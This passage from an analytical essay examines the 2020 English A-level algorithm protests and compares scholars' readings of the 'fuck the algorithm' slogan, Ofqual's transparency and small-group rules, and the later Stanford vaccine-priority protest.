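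The timing also counts against the broader half. Ofqual had consulted the public in April, months before the results, and received about 12,000 replies. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *If you think the A levels algorithm was bad* (2020), just over half of respondents thought it fair to emphasise a school's past performance over teachers' assessments, and a third thought it unfair. So the idea of predicting students' grades from their school's history was public in the spring, but the street protests began only after students had lost grades. Few students may have answered the consultation, and people often don't recognise a harm until it affects them. But the simplest explanation is that students were angry about the grades they got.

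The settlement fits that explanation too. Ofqual let students keep the calculated grade wherever it was higher than the teacher's, which on the August figures would be about 16,000 grades. This shows that the government could end the crisis without giving up every calculated grade. But officials designed the compromise, so it isn't direct evidence of what the protesters wanted.

### An old slogan in a new place

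People had been writing "fuck the algorithm" online for years. Benjamin traced the hashtag on Twitter back to at least 2011, when someone used it in reply to a complaint that Twitter had kept another hashtag off its list of trending topics. The first burst of use around a single event came in February 2016, after Twitter began sorting its timeline by algorithm. Artists used the phrase when Instagram or YouTube stopped showing their work, and by 2018 people could buy a badge with the phrase on it. Benjamin found only a few early uses outside social media and search, including one about insurance.

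Before 2020, the phrase mostly expressed platform users' frustration and their wish to be treated better. An artist angry with Instagram wants more people to see her pictures, and she can take them elsewhere, though not easily. The students had never chosen to use Ofqual's formula and had no other regulator to go to. Benjamin sees the protests as the point when the slogan moved from platforms to public decisions, which seems right. He also quotes the writer Marta Arniani, who called them the first time that people outside the "tech bubble" had taken to the streets against an algorithm and got a reaction from the government.

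Her claim is narrower than Amoore's and easier to defend, but it depends heavily on the word "algorithm". If ministers and the press had called it a "statistical adjustment", the same students with the same grades would probably still have marched, but with different slogans.

Some commentators, including social scientists, thought the students were wrong to target the formula, because Ofqual had built it to carry out a minister's direction. Benjamin replies that these critics focused on a single chant and ignored the placards that named politicians. Benjamin also argues that the decision-makers' choices reached the students through the algorithm, so anger at the algorithm was also anger at the people responsible. The first reply is better because it rests on what protesters wrote, while the second could excuse almost any badly aimed slogan.

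The tweets give some support to Benjamin. Heaton and colleagues examined 18,239 of them to see whom or what people described as acting. People often made the algorithm the grammatical subject, especially early on, writing that it was "ruining lives" or had given students fails. Later, more people pointed to Ofqual and the government. On 26 August, when Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm", the person who wrote that day's most popular tweet in their collection asked who had set its parameters, and answered "ministers!"

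The researchers chose tweets about the algorithm, so this evidence doesn't show how many people were angry with the government and never mentioned the algorithm. Grammar is also a poor guide to blame, since someone can say the bus made her late without blaming the bus.

If Benjamin is right, however, his defence of the slogan weakens Amoore's reading of it. The more "the algorithm" stood for Williamson and Johnson, the more the protest looks like an ordinary campaign against a government decision and the less like a refusal of calculation.

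Attacking a machine to reach its owner has a much older precedent. *Towards Algorithmic Luddism* (Charitsis, Laamanen and Lehtiniemi, 2024) compares the students with the Luddites, English textile workers who began breaking machines in Nottingham in March 1811 and destroyed about a thousand within a year. On its account, the weavers had first petitioned the government and factory owners and proposed taxes on the new technology. They opposed machines that employers used to drive down wages, not machinery in general. By this comparison, the 2020 protests differed from the Luddites' mainly in the kind of machine they opposed.

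### Merit, class and the missing appeal

The economist James Meadway wrote of the "future of protest" two days before Amoore, in a Novara Media column also titled *Fuck the Algorithm*. He explains the anger in terms of merit. People expect an exam grade to reflect a student's own performance against some objective standard, but a formula that gets the averages about right can still be wrong about individuals.

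Complaints about merit differ from complaints about potentiality. A student who appeals to merit believes she already has a certain ability and that the grade mismeasures it. In Amoore's version, what the student will achieve is not yet settled, so there is nothing for a grade to measure. One tweet from the day of the U-turn, with more than 2,000 likes and retweets, said that "your future should be based on your abilities not an algorithm". Despite the word "future", that is a complaint about merit. Meadway's account also easily explains why the same students would have accepted an exam, whereas Amoore's broader objection to reducing people to a single output does not.

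The sociologist David Beer's reading is closer to Amoore's. In openDemocracy's *‘Trapped in a code’*, he argues that students reacted to losing their individuality when the system reduced them to data points in a historic cohort. He borrows the idea that data can "fasten" people in place from the historian Colin Koopman. But Beer also thinks people will tolerate predictions from other people's data for film recommendations, and Meadway says much the same of targeted advertising. If they are right, the students objected to prediction in exams rather than to prediction in general. Amoore resists that distinction, at least for machine learning. She told Johns in the UNSW Centre for Ideas conversation that machine learning has no low-stakes experiments.

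Charitsis and colleagues see the protesting students as acting on shared class interests. They call the formula "academic redlining", after the practice of denying services to people from poor or minority neighbourhoods. Like Amoore, they write of foreclosed futures, but they mean something more concrete, namely lost university places and self-fulfilling predictions.

The formula could have limited the grades of later students. If Ofqual had used it again in 2021, with the three most recent years of results, the calculated grades of 2020 would have become part of each school's record. A school with no A* grades in 2017–19 would probably have got none in 2020, and that would have counted against the next class. This kind of foreclosure can be measured, and people can object to it without a theory of potentiality.

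The class reading explains the signs about poverty and postcodes, and probably much of the public sympathy. It explains less well Bhopal and Myers's finding that students from all backgrounds felt ignored, or comprehensives' gains under the formula.

Kolkman (2020) points out that students had no good way to challenge a grade, which the other accounts mostly leave out. When the results came out, the appeals procedure was complicated and students had to pay to use it, which he thought likely to hurt poorer students most. Universities had little flexibility either, because the government had capped their growth in student numbers at 5% and would fine any that went over.

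The lack of a remedy may best explain what set the formula apart. Exams and teachers' predictions routinely limit people's futures, but a prediction limits them much more when the person cannot disprove it in time. In a normal year, a student whose teacher expects a C can sit the exam and get an A. In August 2020, she could not prove the formula wrong before universities filled their places.

Put this way, Amoore's argument no longer counts against exams, and it keeps her concern for the student who was about to do better than anyone expected. But it also counts against the teachers' grades, because a student whose teacher had underrated her was no better able to prove it after the U-turn than before.

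### How open was the process?

Amoore thought it helped the students that the formula was simple enough for teachers and computer scientists to analyse. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism was gloomier. It called the process "in some ways pretty transparent" because Ofqual had consulted widely, published its decisions in May, faced questions from a parliamentary committee in July and explained its final method at length in August. The calculation was also simple enough to do in Excel. Since this openness and simplicity had not prevented the harm, the Bureau asked what would happen with more secretive systems, and with people less vocal than school-leavers.

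The Bureau is right about the principles, since the May decisions in Ofqual's *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020) did cover statistical standardisation. But the Bureau is too generous about the calculation itself. In July Ofqual issued *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* (2020), the rules that exam boards had to follow. The document is detailed in places, listing twelve levels of match between a student and an earlier GCSE record, but the section headed "Standardisation process" contains only a note that its contents are embargoed until 20 August. The boards had to send Ofqual provisional results by 15 July, so they were already working to rules that the public could not read.

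In the spring, people could therefore discuss whether a school's history should count, but they could not work out how it would affect a particular school. That seems a serious gap in a consultation. Kolkman notes that experts quickly criticised the method's accuracy and the lack of any margin of error on the grades once Ofqual published it on results day. This sequence supports his view that such checks achieve little without a critical audience. The students protested because of their grades, though publication gave them better arguments.

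Amoore made a large mistake about small groups, which she took to mean fewer than 20 students, though even a published rule can be hard to understand. On Ofqual's 2019 figures, about 5% of A-level entries were in groups that would have kept their teachers' grades, including those at schools with no past results in the subject, and roughly another 15% would have received a blend of teachers' grades and the statistical prediction. If every group with an average size of up to 20 had kept its teachers' grades, that would have covered nearly 29% of entries. Ofqual simulated limits of 10 and 20, but that version would still have blended the grades of groups in between. Assuming generous teachers, it estimated that those limits would put the share of A and A* grades 1.5 percentage points above the statistical prediction, compared with 0.9 for the limits of 5 and 15 that it chose.

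Ofqual lists three considerations in setting the limits: how reliable the statistics would be, how lenient the results might become, and how many students it could treat in the same way. It does not list which schools could afford small classes. The Bureau noted at the time that the advantage to such schools had apparently not been examined.

### After August 2020

Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, and Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, both lost their jobs over the affair. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, appeared before MPs on 2 September. According to a tweet that Heaton and colleagues quote, he admitted that the decision to use an algorithm was a "fundamental mistake". That reported admission is closer to what the protesters had demanded than Johnson's talk of a mutant algorithm, which implied that a good idea had malfunctioned.

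The chant returned in December 2020 at Stanford Hospital in California, which had used an algorithm to decide which staff should get the first Covid-19 vaccines. The algorithm put senior doctors and administrators, many of them working from home, ahead of younger staff treating patients. Benjamin reports that staff protested inside the hospital, chanting "algorithms suck" and "fuck the algorithm". Managers said the algorithm had not worked as intended, but had to accept responsibility in public. Benjamin thinks the earlier protest in England made it harder for them to dismiss the problem as a technical error. That is plausible, although doctors with an obvious grievance during a pandemic might have had the same effect without it.

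The Stanford protest shows that the slogan could be used elsewhere, but not that it kept the meaning Amoore gives it. Nobody there had predicted what a junior doctor might become. The staff were angry that the hospital had put the wrong people first, and a fairer order of priority would have answered their complaint.

Later uses of the hashtag were just as mixed. Benjamin found people applying it to facial recognition, Palestine and Twitter's treatment of indigenous rights groups, while others kept using it to complain about Instagram. He says that its use grew after the protests and turned more to social issues, but he mostly gives examples and doesn't provide a count of tweets before and after. One user already compared the slogan with the start-ups that had begun selling audits of algorithms.

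Meadway's column gives a reason to expect few repeats of the protests. He thought the exam grades combined four features: a mass process, public results, a separate result for each person, and a judgement of merit with real consequences. Most algorithms have only one or two of these. A visa applicant, for example, gets an individual decision with major consequences, but receives it alone, without a group to protest alongside. The Stanford case had the first three features and high stakes but no judgement of merit, so his list may be slightly too strict.

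In August 2020, before the A-level results came out, lawyers defeated the Home Office's visa algorithm and the court of appeal ruled against South Wales Police over facial recognition, so legal resistance to public algorithms was already under way. Benjamin's later examples do not include another government that withdrew an algorithm because of street protests. Charitsis and colleagues, who would like to see many more such protests, wrote in 2024 that industries and public institutions were increasingly adopting algorithmic management despite the resistance.
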